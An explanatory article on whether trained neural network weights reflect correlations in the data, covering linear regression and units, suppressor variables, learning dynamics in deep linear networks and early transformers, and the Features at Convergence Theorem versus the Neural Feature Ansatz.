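# Do Trained Network Weights Reflect Correlations in the Data?

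## Weights, correlations and the assumption that connects them

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that turns a list of input numbers into one or more output numbers through many multiplications and additions. A weight is a number by which the network multiplies a signal before passing it on. The weights start at random values, and an automatic procedure called training adjusts them until the outputs come close to the known answers in a set of examples. Because the examples drive every adjustment, people tend to read the finished weights as a record of the examples and expect a large weight wherever an input really goes together with the answer. This expectation is right for some networks and badly wrong for others.

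Dive into Deep Learning's *Linear Regression*, a chapter of an online textbook, opens with the example of predicting house prices. The predicted price is w₁ × area + w₂ × age + b, where area and age are the inputs, w₁ and w₂ are the weights, and b is the bias, a constant offset. The actual price, which the model has to predict, is the target. This model is a neural network with a single artificial neuron. Larger networks arrange many neurons in layers, and each layer feeds its outputs to the next. The layers between the input and the final output are called hidden layers. A neuron's activation is its output for a given example. Most hidden neurons also apply a nonlinear function to their weighted sum, often a rectifier, which replaces negative values with zero.

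### A model with one weight

The textbook also has an example small enough to work through on paper. It has three data points, with inputs 0, 1 and 2 and targets 1, 1 and 0, and the model is prediction = w × input + b. Training needs a loss, which measures how bad the predictions are. Here the loss is half the squared error, averaged over the examples, where the error is the prediction minus the target.

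Training starts at w = 0 and b = 2/3, so every prediction equals the average target. The errors are −1/3, −1/3 and 2/3, and the loss is 1/9. For each weight, the gradient gives the rate at which the loss rises as that weight rises. With this loss, the rate for w is the average of input times error, which is (0 − 1/3 + 4/3)/3 = 1/3. Since raising w would raise the loss, training lowers w a little, computes the gradient again and repeats. The process settles at w = −1/2 and b = 7/6, where the loss reaches its minimum of 1/36.

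Covariance measures how far two quantities vary together. To compute it, we multiply the two quantities' deviations from their own averages for each example, then average the products. Here the input deviations are −1, 0 and 1, the target deviations are 1/3, 1/3 and −2/3, and the covariance is −1/3. Correlation is covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations, which are the usual measure of spread. This division confines correlation to the range from −1 to 1, and here it is about −0.87.

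The trained weight is the covariance divided by the variance (the squared standard deviation) of the input. Here, −1/3 divided by 2/3 gives −1/2. With one input and a straight line, the assumption therefore holds at least for the sign. The weight is negative when the correlation is negative and zero when the correlation is zero, but its size is less informative.

### The effect of units

Suppose the three inputs are distances in kilometres, and someone re-enters them in metres, as 0, 1,000 and 2,000. The best weight shrinks in magnitude by a factor of 1,000, from −0.5 to −0.0005. The predictions stay the same, because −0.0005 × 2,000 equals −0.5 × 2. The covariance grows in magnitude by the same factor, to about −333, and the correlation does not change.

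Gelman (2007), in *Scaling regression inputs by dividing by two standard deviations*, gives an example from survey data. A straight-line fit of the logarithm of men's earnings to their height has a slope of 0.024 with height in inches, 0.00096 in millimetres and 1,549 in miles. Height doesn't matter more when it is measured in miles, but people make the same kind of mistake whenever they compare raw weights on inputs with different units.

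The usual fix is to multiply each weight by the standard deviation of its input. In an unpenalised linear fit, standardising the inputs before training gives the same result. In the three-point example, the rescaled weight is −0.41 whether the input is in kilometres or metres. Gelman prefers to use two standard deviations, which makes an input such as height comparable with a yes-or-no input. He acknowledges that rescaling still leaves weights dependent on the sample, since a wider range of heights would give height a larger rescaled weight even if the relation between height and earnings were identical.

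Moving an input's zero point can also change the weights. Gelman fits a model of party identification to answers from 989 Americans, with inputs that include income, political ideology and the product of the two. The weight on income is −0.43 in the raw version and 0.41 after centring and rescaling, though both versions fit the data equally well. The raw weight describes the effect of income for a person whose ideology score is zero, which is impossible because the scale runs from 1 to 7.

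The data do not fix the scale of the weights inside a network. Multiplying a hidden rectifier neuron's bias and incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the network's output unchanged for every input, because the smaller outgoing weights cancel the tenfold increase in the neuron's signal. Weight decay, a training penalty on the sum of squared weights, removes some of this freedom by favouring an even split between incoming and outgoing weights. It also makes the predictions depend on the choice of input units. An input measured in metres rather than kilometres needs only a tiny weight, so the penalty barely affects it.

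### Correlated with what?

"Correlation" can refer to several pairs of quantities in the same network. In the house example, area (an input) may correlate with price (the target). Two inputs may also correlate with each other, such as area and age if newer houses tend to be larger. Both correlations are properties of the data and do not depend on the network.

Correlations between internal activations also depend on the weights. If two inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and one hidden neuron outputs their sum while its neighbour outputs only the first input, the two activations have a correlation of about 0.71. They correlate because the neurons share an input, even though no weight connects the two neurons.

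*Direct dependencies between neurons explain activity* (2025) draws the same distinction for biological neurons, treating the correlation between two neurons and the weight between them as separate quantities. It models each recorded neuron as a logistic unit, whose probability of firing is an S-shaped function of a weighted sum of its inputs. In a population from the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, a few of the inferred weights are orders of magnitude stronger than the average. Removing the vast majority of a model neuron's inputs barely changes its output, which suggests that the code is highly redundant. In such a code, a neuron's activity can be predicted from many others, even though only a few connections are needed to reproduce it.

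### Three claims in one

People who read weights as a record of the data usually make three claims at once:

- A relation in the data produces a large weight.
- A large weight shows a relation in the data.
- A large weight shows that the network uses the input.

"Large" has to mean large after correcting for units, or none of the three can hold. Even then, any of them can fail while another holds, so each needs its own test.

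An input that predicts the target but has a weight near zero would refute the claim that relations produce large weights. How easy it is to find one depends on what counts as a relation. If an input takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often and the target is its square, the input determines the target completely, yet their covariance is zero and the best-fitting straight line is flat. This example does not refute the narrower claim that correlations produce large weights. Refuting that claim requires an input that correlates with the target and still gets almost no weight.

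A large weight on an input unrelated to the target is a counterexample to the claim that a large weight shows a relation. Statisticians have long known one kind, the suppressor variable, which improves prediction by cancelling noise in another input. A simpler case is a pixel that is black (value 0) in every training image. The gradient for its weight is input times error, so it is always zero, and without weight decay the weight stays at its random starting value. Multiplying each weight by its input's standard deviation detects the black pixel, because the product is zero, but it does not detect the suppressor.

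A network uses an input if changing that input, with the network fixed, changes the output. The common test is ablation, which replaces a signal with zero or its average value to see what the network can no longer do. By this definition, a network can use the black pixel even though it carried no information in training, because painting it white may change the output. A large weight on an input that can change without affecting the output would refute the claim about use. This is impossible in a single-layer linear model, because changing the input by 1 changes the output by exactly w. It becomes possible with one hidden layer. For example, if an input reaches two hidden neurons with a weight of 5 each, and the output is the first activation minus the second, both weights are large but the input has no effect.

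Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, tested whether the size of a neuron's weights reflects its contribution to a trained network's accuracy, looking at hidden neurons rather than inputs. They trained networks with one hidden layer of 5 to 200 neurons to classify handwritten digits, ten times per configuration. They measured each neuron's contribution by setting its activation to zero, with many different combinations of the other neurons disabled, and averaging the effect on accuracy. They then compared this contribution with the average absolute size of the neuron's incoming and outgoing weights.

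In networks of up to about 50 neurons, trained without any penalty on the weights, the correlation between weight size and contribution was close to zero. It rose in larger networks. With a penalty it was high at every size, especially with an L1 penalty, which acts on absolute values and drives many weights close to zero. Dixit and colleagues suggest that a network with barely enough neurons needs all of them, so weight size is a poor guide to which ones matter. If they are right, the neurons contribute similar amounts and there is little variation for weight size to track, so a correlation near zero does not mean that neurons with large weights contribute little. Ranking neurons by weight in such a network is still close to useless.

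### Where people rely on the assumption

Ranking inputs by weight is the clearest case. An older edition of *Dive into Deep Learning* describes weights as determining each input's influence on the prediction. This is true of a linear model, but it is easily misread as "the input with the largest weight matters most". Scikit-learn's *Common pitfalls in the interpretation of coefficients of linear models* shows why that reading is wrong. It fits a linear model of the logarithm of hourly wages to 1985 survey records of 534 people. The largest raw weight, −0.117, is for not being a union member, while the weights for experience and age are 0.035 and −0.031 per year. But experience and age vary by decades across the sample. When each weight is multiplied by its input's standard deviation, experience and age come to roughly 0.43 and −0.36, much larger in magnitude than union membership at about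 −0.05.

Correcting for units reverses the ranking, but age still has a large negative weight, even though wages rise with age in a plot of the two alone. The weight describes how wages differ with age among people with the same experience, education and so on, whereas the plot holds nothing constant. The scikit-learn developers also fit a lasso, a linear model with an L1 penalty, which drops either age or experience, and they warn that an input dropped this way may still be related to the outcome. Such an input could be a counterexample to the narrower version of the claim about relations and weights.

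Practitioners often display the first-layer weights of image networks as pictures. A first-layer neuron multiplies each red, green and blue pixel value in a small patch by its own weight, so the weights can be displayed as a patch of the same size. Among all patches with the same sum of squared pixel values, the one proportional to the weights gives the largest weighted sum, so the picture shows the pattern that most excites the neuron. Practitioners take smooth pictures as a sign of successful training, and speckled ones as a hint that the network may have trained too little or overfitted, meaning it fitted accidents of the training examples. Viewing first-layer weights this way is about as safe as interpreting weights gets, but whether the pattern correlates with the target or affects the final output depends on the layers above.

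Reading those higher layers is much more ambitious. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) compare a network's weights to the instructions of a compiled computer program. Using examples from InceptionV1, an image classifier, they try to work out from the weights how groups of connected neurons, or circuits, produce behaviour. They name three obstacles.

One problem is contextualization, because a strong weight between two hidden neurons can't be interpreted until we know what each neuron responds to. Voss and colleagues label neurons with feature visualizations, which are synthetic images that strongly activate them. With these labels, they could see that a car detector responds to windows above wheels. Since the labels don't come from the weight alone, a circuit diagram of this sort already contains a good deal of evidence about activations.

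Another obstacle is that neurons may interact indirectly, through several layers. To handle this, the paper multiplies successive weight matrices into "expanded weights", ignoring the nonlinear steps or replacing them with linear ones. This sometimes reveals a simple structure. For example, the expanded weights of one neuron that detects a black-and-white centre show that its inputs together test for the absence of colour in the middle.

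The sum can also hide an influence completely. InceptionV1 has boundary detectors that respond to a change between fine and coarse texture in either direction. Fine texture excites such a detector along one path and inhibits it along another, depending on the context. The two effects cancel in the expanded weights, so a reader who trusted the sum would think that fine texture did not affect the detector.

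The last obstacle is dimensionality and scale, because there are far too many weights to look at. Voss and colleagues generally pick the largest, and admit that they do not know how much they miss by leaving out the long tail of small ones. They worry about this because some neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Factoring the weights into a few components avoids some of the selection, but the components can be polysemantic as well. Choosing the largest weights assumes that size tracks importance. Pruning, which shrinks a trained network by setting some of its weights to zero, rests on the same assumption. Large weights may also be misleading. A preliminary note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of articles on the internal workings of language models, warns that superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions,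 creates "interference weights" between features, and calls this a big problem for analyzing circuits.

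## How training turns correlations into weights

The three-point example uses gradient descent for training. Each step subtracts from every weight its gradient times the learning rate, a small number that sets the step size. To see how correlations get into the weights, we can start with a linear model that has any number of inputs, with all its weights at zero and its bias at the average target.

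Every prediction now equals the average target, so every error is the target's deviation from its average with the sign reversed. The gradient for a weight is the average of its input times the error, which here is minus the covariance of the input and the target. After one step, therefore:

weight = learning rate × covariance of input and target

In the three-point example, the covariance is −1/3, so the first step with a learning rate of 0.3 moves the weight from 0 to −0.1. With a hundred inputs, this step would set each weight to 0.3 times the covariance of its own input with the target, regardless of the other ninety-nine. The assumption that weights record correlations is most accurate at this point in training.

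The starting bias matters, though, because a model without one starts by predicting zero, and its first step makes each weight proportional to the average of input times target. That average can be large for unrelated quantities. If an input stays near 5 and the target near 10, their average product is about 50 even when their covariance is zero.

From the second step on, the errors also include the model's own predictions. If the inputs are uncorrelated with each other and we measure them from their averages, each step changes a weight by the learning rate times (covariance − weight × input variance). In the three-point example, the weight goes from −0.1 to −0.18 to −0.244 and continues towards −0.5. This limit is the covariance divided by the variance, which is the weight that makes the bracketed term zero.

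So the weights are proportional to covariance with the target at the start of training and to that covariance divided by the input's variance at the end, and these can give different rankings of the inputs. If one input has variance 4 and covariance 2 with the target, and another has variance 1 and covariance 1, both are equally correlated with the target. But the first input has twice the weight of the second after the first step, and half the weight at the end (0.5 against 1). Standardising the inputs makes the two rankings the same, because every input then has a variance of 1.

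### A second layer of weights

*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) solves the equations for how a linear network with two layers of weights changes during training. The network receives an item, such as a canary, and has to output its properties, such as the ability to fly. One weight matrix, W₁, turns the input x into hidden activations, and a second, W₂, turns those into the prediction W₂W₁x. A single matrix equal to W₂W₁ would compute the same thing, so the extra layer adds nothing to what the network can represent, but it greatly changes the course of training.

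With small steps, the weights change at these average rates:

τ × rate of change of W₁ = W₂ᵀ (C − W₂W₁Σ)

τ × rate of change of W₂ = (C − W₂W₁Σ) W₁ᵀ

C holds the average product of every output with every input, and Σ the average product of every pair of inputs. Saxe and colleagues call both correlation matrices, although they do not rescale the entries. The time constant τ depends on the learning rate and the number of examples, and ᵀ swaps a matrix's rows and columns. As in the one-layer model, the bracket is the covariance minus the part the predictions already account for. But each layer's change is now multiplied by the other layer's weights, so if both layers started at exactly zero, neither would ever change. Training therefore starts from small random weights.

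To solve these equations, Saxe and colleagues assume that the inputs are uncorrelated and have the same scale, which makes Σ the identity matrix (ones on the diagonal, zeros elsewhere). They then use a singular value decomposition, which works for any matrix, to write C as a sum of simple parts called modes. Each mode has a pattern over the inputs, a pattern over the outputs and a strength, called the singular value. In their example with a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose, one mode separates animals from plants. Its input pattern is positive for the canary and the salmon and negative for the oak and the rose, and its output pattern is positive for the ability to move. Weaker modes separate the bird from the fish and the flower from the tree.

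Under these assumptions the modes do not interfere with each other, and one mode is enough to show how they grow. Picture one input, one hidden neuron and one output, with both weights equal to c. The learned strength of the mode is a = c², and s is its strength in the data. Each weight grows at the rate c(s − a)/τ, so a grows at the rate 2a(s − a)/τ. While a is tiny, growth is slow because it is proportional to a. It then accelerates, and it levels off as a approaches s. The exact solution, starting from a₀, is an S-shaped curve:

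a(t) = s e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀)

The strength s appears in the exponent, so a strong mode rises much earlier than a weak one, as well as ending higher. For example, two modes might have strengths 3 and 1 in the data and both start at 0.001.

| Time (in units of τ) | Learned strength, mode of strength 3 | Learned strength, mode of strength 1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 1 |
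| 1 | 0.36 | 0.007 | 48 |
| 2 | 2.95 | 0.05 | 57 |
| 3 | 3.00 | 0.29 | 10 |
| 4 | 3.00 | 0.75 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 3.00 | 0.96 | 3.1 |

At two time constants, the strong mode is almost complete and the weak mode has hardly begun. The ratio of their strengths in the network is then 57 to 1, compared with 3 to 1 in the data. With a single layer of weights starting from zero, the ratio would be 3 to 1 throughout training, and the strengths at two time constants would be about 2.59 and 0.86.

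The distortion can also make individual weights nearly equal when the covariances behind them are not. Suppose there are two inputs and two targets, and each input has covariance 2 with its own target and 1 with the other. The covariance matrix has a mode of strength 3, which links the sum of the inputs to the sum of the targets, and a mode of strength 1, which links the differences. At two time constants, the effective weights (the entries of W₂W₁) are about 1.50 between each input and its own target and 1.45 between each input and the other target, instead of 2 and 1. Both predicted targets therefore rise with both inputs, but each depends only slightly more on its own input than on the other.

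An effective weight can be large even where the covariance is zero. Saxe and colleagues show this with a network's prediction that a salmon can fly. The prediction rises in the middle of training because the network first learns the strong modes that the salmon shares with the canary. It falls again once the network has learned the mode that separates birds from fish. Saxe and colleagues call such temporary rises illusory correlations and prove that they never occur in a network with one layer of weights.

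In one example with the same strengths of 3 and 1, the first input has covariances of 0 and 1.73 with the two targets, and the second has covariances of 1.73 and 2. At two time constants, the effective weight from the first input to the first target is about 0.70, even though their covariance is zero. The weight returns to zero as the weaker mode grows. The example shows that a large weight need not reflect a relation in the data, but only for a network that has not finished training.

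The solution determines the product W₂W₁, which reflects the correlations in the data, but not the two layers separately. If we mix the hidden activations with any invertible matrix and undo the mixing in the next layer, the predictions do not change. When training starts from small random weights, this mixing is close to a rotation, and those weights determine which one. A weight from an input to a particular hidden neuron may therefore be large in one training run and near zero in another, even with the same data and final predictions.

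We only partly know how far this carries over to ordinary networks. Saxe and colleagues compare their solution with an earlier simulation of a nonlinear network trained on animals and plants, which qualitatively followed the same order. It learned to separate animals from plants, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, then individual items. The loss also matters. Language models usually train on cross-entropy, which penalises a low probability for the correct answer. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) reports experiments in which the strongest modes came first with both squared error and cross-entropy. Their strengths settled at the best values with squared error but kept growing in the same order with cross-entropy, so the size of a weight in a model trained with cross-entropy depends on how long it was trained.

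Kumar and Haupt (2024), in *Early Directional Convergence in Deep Homogeneous Neural Networks for Small Initializations*, give a more general result about early training in nonlinear networks. They study networks in which multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a fixed power of that constant. If the starting weights are small enough, they stay small for a while, but their direction changes and approaches one that meets the first-order conditions for a maximum of the "neural correlation function". This function measures the correlation between the targets and the output of the whole network (*Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit*, 2025). Early training therefore still depends on a correlation, but it is between the targets and the nonlinear combination of inputs that the network computes. An input that has no correlation with the target on its own can be part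 of that combination.

### The first weights of a language model

A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Its attention layers let each position in the text draw on earlier positions. *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (Im, Oh and colleagues, 2026) applies the first-step argument to transformers that consist only of attention layers and represent each token by its own input. Every weight matrix is then a table with one row and one column per token, or a product of tables that a reader can interpret in the same way.

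Three statistics of the training text, which Im and colleagues call basis functions, describe the early weights:

- The bigram mapping records how often token j directly follows token i. Its entry is P(i) × P(j given i) − P(i)/V, where P stands for relative frequency and V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary.
- The interchangeability mapping is the bigram mapping multiplied by its own transpose, and records how similar the tokens are that come before i and before j. In a collection of children's stories, "happy" scores high with "sad" and "excited".
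- The context mapping records how often j appears anywhere earlier in the text than i, averaged over positions. In the same stories "fish" scores high with "pond" and "lake".

If all the weights start at zero, the first training step changes only the output matrix, which maps a token's representation to predictions of the next token. This matrix becomes the learning rate times the bigram mapping. The value matrices, which determine what information an attention layer passes on, first change at the second step and combine the context and bigram mappings. The attention matrices, which determine how strongly one position draws on another, first change at the third step, following a longer formula that uses all three statistics.

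The bigram mapping differs slightly from a covariance because its second term subtracts the value expected if every next token were equally likely, rather than the value expected from how common token j is. Suppose "truck" and the full stop each follow "red" 5% of the time. They get the same first-step weight from "red", even if "truck" is rare elsewhere and the full stop follows most words about 5% of the time. The model has no separate bias for common tokens, so its weights have to encode token frequencies, as in the linear model without a bias. The factor P(i) also keeps the weights from a rare token i small, however predictable the next token is.

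Word-embedding models, which give each word a short list of numbers, handle frequency differently. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) builds on a 2025 result by Karkada and colleagues, who showed that these models learn the strongest modes of a normalised table of word co-occurrences. The table is close to pointwise mutual information, which is the logarithm of the ratio between how often two words occur together and how often they would if they were unrelated. A word doesn't get large entries in this table just for being common. The weights of both kinds of model therefore reflect the statistics of the text, but they reflect different statistics.

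The theorem of Im and colleagues says how long their formulas stay accurate. For a model with L layers trained on sequences of T tokens, with learning rate η and small random starting weights, it covers the first s steps as long as

s ≤ (1/η) × the smaller of 5/(8√T) and 1/(12L)

Within this range, the output matrix differs from sη times the bigram mapping by at most 3s²η², measured as the square root of the sum of squared differences between entries. The error bounds for the other matrices grow with higher powers of sη.

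This is a very short time in their main experiment. They trained a three-layer model on TinyStories, a collection of simple generated stories, with a vocabulary of 3,000 words, sequences of 200 tokens and a learning rate of 0.005. The bound comes to five steps, while the experiment ran for 3,200 steps (100 passes through 65,536 sequences in batches of 2,048). Most of the evidence about how long the match lasts therefore comes from the measurements rather than the theorem.

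Im and colleagues compared predicted and actual weights by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two matrices are proportional and 0 if they are orthogonal. Over all 100 passes, the similarity never fell below 0.9985 for the output matrix, 0.9992 for the value matrices and 0.9995 for the attention matrices. With a vocabulary of 10,000 word pieces, the minimum over 10 passes was 0.998. The match is impressive, but the learning rate was so small that the model stayed close to its starting point.

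A run with a learning rate of 0.05 is more informative about later training, though the theorem does not cover even one step of it. All the matrices still had a cosine similarity to their predictions of at least 0.9 after 30 passes and above 0.7 after 100. By then the loss had fallen from 8.00, the value for guessing evenly among 3,000 words, to 5.35. Since a cosine of 0.7 means that about half of a matrix's sum of squared weights lies along the prediction, simple counts of the training text still explain about half of that sum or more in a model that has learned a good deal.

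Im and colleagues also removed the predicted component from one matrix at a time and measured the loss again. Removing it from the output matrix raised the loss from 5.35 to 8.29, which is worse than random guessing. Removing it from a value matrix raised the loss to between 6.19 and 6.53. Removing it from an attention matrix left the loss between 5.35 and 5.36, even though the predicted component was present there too. Weights can therefore match text statistics accurately without the network depending on the matching part. Im and colleagues had expected this order of effects because the attention matrices receive the smallest early updates.

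For a more realistic test, they used Pythia-1.4B, an open language model with published copies from many stages of training. Its weights do not form tables of tokens, so they passed every token through the model and compared the correlations between tokens in each layer with the formulas' predictions. Early in training, the two agreed strongly in nearly all layers, except in the first layer's attention. Later, the model gradually drifted from the formulas, starting with the earlier layers. This comparison is less direct than the one on TinyStories, but it makes it unlikely that the early match occurs only in small models without other components.

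### The balance at the end of training

A different argument applies once training has stopped changing the weights. It requires weight decay, but it doesn't require small starting weights or depend on the path training took. If the loss includes a penalty of λ/2 times the sum of squared weights, then at a stationary point, where the gradient of the total loss is zero, the gradient from the penalty exactly cancels the gradient from the data for each weight.

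For one layer with weight matrix W, let h be the layer's input on a training example and g the gradient of the unpenalised loss with respect to the layer's output Wh. The balance is then

λW = −average of g hᵀ

For a single weight, this means that λ times the weight from signal j to neuron k equals minus the average of gₖ × hⱼ. This identity appears in a proof in *The Features at Convergence Theorem* (Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues, 2025). The identity holds for any layer that multiplies its input by a matrix, whatever nonlinear steps come before or after.

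In a linear model with half the squared error as its loss, g is the prediction minus the target. Each weight is therefore 1/λ times the average product of its input and the remaining error (the target minus the prediction). The weights were proportional to the inputs' covariance with the target at the first step, but at the end they are proportional to the inputs' covariance with the remaining error.

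Ridge regression, a linear fit with weight decay, gives a quick check of the identity. For one input with its mean subtracted, the best weight is the covariance divided by (variance + λ). In the three-point example, the covariance is −1/3 and the variance is 2/3, so λ = 1/3 gives a weight of −1/3. The covariance of the input with the remaining error is then −1/3 + (1/3 × 2/3) = −1/9, which equals λ times the weight, as expected. With λ = 0.01, the weight is about −0.493 and the remaining covariance is only about −0.0049. The weight can be near its full size even when almost no correlation remains, because the identity divides the remaining covariance by a small λ.

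With a single input, the covariance with the remaining error is a fixed fraction of the covariance with the target, so either could explain the sign and ordering of the weights. If two uncorrelated inputs each have a covariance of 1 with the target, but variances of 1 and 4, then with λ = 1 their weights are 0.5 and 0.2. These weights match the inputs' covariances with the remaining error, not their equal covariances with the target. The two kinds of covariance differ much more when the inputs are correlated, which the next section covers.

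In a hidden layer, g is the error signal passed back through the later layers, so it also depends on how those layers use each neuron. The identity then describes the weights only in terms of quantities that themselves depend on the weights. A network of this kind with every weight and bias at zero can satisfy the identity without having learned anything, because no error signal reaches its hidden layers.

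With weight decay, the identity requires the weight of the always-black pixel to be zero at a stationary point, because that pixel's h is zero in every example. Without weight decay, the identity only requires the average product of g and h to be zero, which gives no information about the size of W.

### Two accounts of learned features

Because the neurons of a hidden layer can swap or mix their roles, Boix-Adsera and colleagues look at WᵀW rather than at W. Its diagonal entry for a signal is the sum of the squared weights leaving that signal, and its off-diagonal entries show how far two signals feed the same neurons. If we multiply both sides of the identity by Wᵀ, the right-hand side becomes simpler. By the chain rule, Wᵀg is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's input, which we can call d. The result is the Features at Convergence Theorem:

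WᵀW = −(1/λ) × average of d hᵀ

On the diagonal, the theorem gives the sum of squared weights leaving a signal as 1/λ times the average of −dⱼ × hⱼ. This product measures how fast the loss would fall if we scaled the signal up slightly. A signal has large outgoing weights at the end of training if strengthening it slightly would still lower the loss on average and only the penalty prevents training from doing so.

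The theorem competes with an older idea, the Neural Feature Ansatz (an ansatz is an educated guess at the form of a solution). In *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022) proposed that WᵀW is proportional to the average gradient outer product, or AGOP. To compute the AGOP, we take the gradient of the network's output with respect to the layer's input, multiply it by its transpose and average over the examples. Its diagonal entries are the average squared sensitivities of the output to each signal. Later versions of the ansatz raise the AGOP to some power, usually 1/2, which changes the strengths of its modes but not their patterns.

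The Ansatz therefore relates weights to how the network uses its signals, since the signals with large weights are those to which the output is most sensitive on the training data. It includes neither the target nor the error. The Features at Convergence Theorem, by contrast, relates weights to correlation, measured by the products of signals and loss gradients that remain at the end of training.

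Considerable evidence suggests that the Ansatz is often roughly right. Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained networks with five hidden layers on 121 tabular classification tasks, and the median correlation between WᵀW and the AGOP was above 0.85. On four tasks with photographs of faces, the correlation in the first layer was at least 0.97. However, they reduced the influence of the random start by initialising the first layer near zero and subtracting the initial weights before computing WᵀW.

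Radhakrishnan and colleagues studied a network that detects lipstick with 90.79% accuracy. Its largest first-layer weights were on pixels around the eyes. When they gave every test face the same person's lips, accuracy dropped by only 3.66%, but replacing the eyes lowered it by 27.22%. The weights correctly showed that the network relied on the eyes, whose appearance correlates with wearing lipstick, more than on the lips themselves.

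Some of the agreement between the two matrices doesn't depend on training, because W appears in both. Beaglehole, Mitliagkas and Agarwala (2024) point out in *Feature learning as alignment* that the AGOP equals WᵀKW, where K depends on how sensitive the output is to each neuron of the layer. In one task, the correlation fell from 0.93 to 0.53 when they replaced K with a matrix that had the same mode strengths but random patterns. The difference between the two figures is a better measure of what the Ansatz explains than the 0.93 alone.

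Beaglehole and colleagues trace the rest to the first steps of training. If the network's outputs start at zero and the loss is squared error, the first changes to WᵀW and to the AGOP are built from the same products of inputs and targets and differ only by one extra factor. They prove that these changes line up perfectly for very wide networks with one hidden layer and inputs spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere. The proof also requires the average product of input and target to be nonzero, so it relies on ordinary input-target correlation. If the starting weights are large, the initial randomness dominates and the Ansatz may never hold.

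Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025) prove in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks* that the Ansatz holds exactly, with a power of 1/L, for linear networks with L layers of weights if training takes very small steps and adjacent layers start in balance. With weight decay, any initial imbalance shrinks exponentially, so the result also holds in the limit for unbalanced starts.

The Ansatz can fail with a single nonlinear step. Tansley and colleagues take the target max(x₁, 0) + max(x₂, 0), which two rectifier neurons without biases can compute exactly, one for each input. No neuron receives both inputs, so the off-diagonal entries of WᵀW are zero. The off-diagonal entries of the AGOP are non-zero because both neurons are active together on a quarter of the examples, and they stay non-zero when the AGOP is raised to any power. The Ansatz is therefore not an exact law, but it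 holds approximately in this example, where the cosine similarity between WᵀW and the AGOP raised to the power 1/2 is about 0.97.

Boix-Adsera and colleagues tested both accounts on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. They trained rectifier networks with squared error and a weight decay of 0.0001 until the training loss was at most 0.001, with five runs for each dataset. The networks had five hidden layers according to the main text, but the appendix lists a depth of 3. At convergence, the correlation between the two sides of the theorem was generally higher than the correlation between WᵀW and the AGOP.

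The theorem is an identity, so close agreement mainly shows that training had come near a stationary point. The Ansatz, by contrast, could have failed but mostly held. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between the theorem's right-hand side and WᵀW was low for most of training and rose sharply only near the end, so the theorem is not a reliable description of a network that has not converged.

The theorem and the Ansatz also pick out much the same inputs on ordinary data. Boix-Adsera and colleagues used each formula to reweight the inputs of a kernel method, which predicts from the similarity between examples. Across 120 tabular datasets, average accuracy was about 85.2% with the theorem, 85.1% with the Ansatz and 83.7% without reweighting.

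To separate the two, they built a dataset with four inputs and the target τx₁x₂ + x₃x₄, where τ is now a small constant, 0.02 in the experiment. Nearly every example is the same point, with x₁ = x₂ = 1 and x₃ = x₄ = 0. With a probability of 1 in 100,000, an example instead has all four inputs drawn at random from 0, 1 and 2. The network has one hidden layer, whose neurons square their weighted sums.

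At the common point, a small change in x₁ or x₂ changes the target by 0.02 times as much. A small change in x₃ or x₄ alone has no effect, because the other is zero. The AGOP averages over the data, so it is concentrated on x₁ and x₂. But the network also has to learn the x₃x₄ term from the rare examples, and that term's coefficient is fifty times larger. Weight decay keeps the weights as small as the function allows, so most of the weight goes to x₃ and x₄. After a million steps, WᵀW had a cosine similarity of 0.994 with the theorem's prediction and less than 0.068 with the AGOP.

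The two inputs with the largest weights in this network are zero in at least 99,999 of every 100,000 examples. Setting either one to zero would leave the output unchanged on almost all the data, so this kind of ablation would miss an input that the network depends on heavily in the rare cases when it isn't zero.

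## When the inputs are correlated with one another

If the inputs of a linear model are uncorrelated, each weight settles at its input's covariance with the target divided by the input's variance. This rule fails when the inputs are correlated, because changing one weight changes the best value of the others. The rule rarely holds exactly for real data, because neighbouring pixels are correlated and so are most facts about a person.

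To find the best weights for correlated inputs, we set the gradients for all the weights to zero together. If we measure every quantity from its average, the result is the least-squares solution:

w = Σ⁻¹c

Here c lists the covariance of each input with the target, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, with their variances on the diagonal. When the inputs are uncorrelated, multiplying c by Σ⁻¹ only divides each covariance by that input's variance. Otherwise it also combines the covariances of different inputs, so the weight on one input depends on how the others covary with the target.

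Two inputs are enough to show the mixing. Suppose we standardise the inputs and the target, and the inputs have correlations r₁ and r₂ with the target and ρ with each other. Then

w₁ = (r₁ − ρr₂)/(1 − ρ²)

w₂ = (r₂ − ρr₁)/(1 − ρ²)

With two inputs, the least-squares weight on each depends on that input's correlation with the target, minus the part that comes through the other input. With any number of inputs, the weight on an input is the covariance of the target with the part of that input that the other inputs can't predict, divided by the variance of that part. A least-squares weight therefore reflects the target's correlation with this leftover part rather than with the whole input.

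The leftover part of an input can correlate with the target very differently from the input itself. If r₁ = 0.6, r₂ = 0.48 and ρ = 0.8, the second weight is exactly zero, even though the second input has a correlation of 0.48 with the target. This refutes the narrower claim that correlations produce large weights. If r₂ is 0.4 instead, the second weight is −0.22, opposite in sign to the correlation. The weight on age in scikit-learn's wage model is negative for the same reason, because age and experience rise together.

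### An uninformative input with the larger weight

An input can also get a large weight without any correlation with the target. Suppose one scale weighs people in their clothes and another weighs the clothes alone. If clothing weight is uncorrelated with body weight, the second reading by itself is useless for predicting body weight. But the best prediction from both readings is the first minus the second, so the first gets a weight of 1 and the second, called a suppressor variable, gets a weight of −1.

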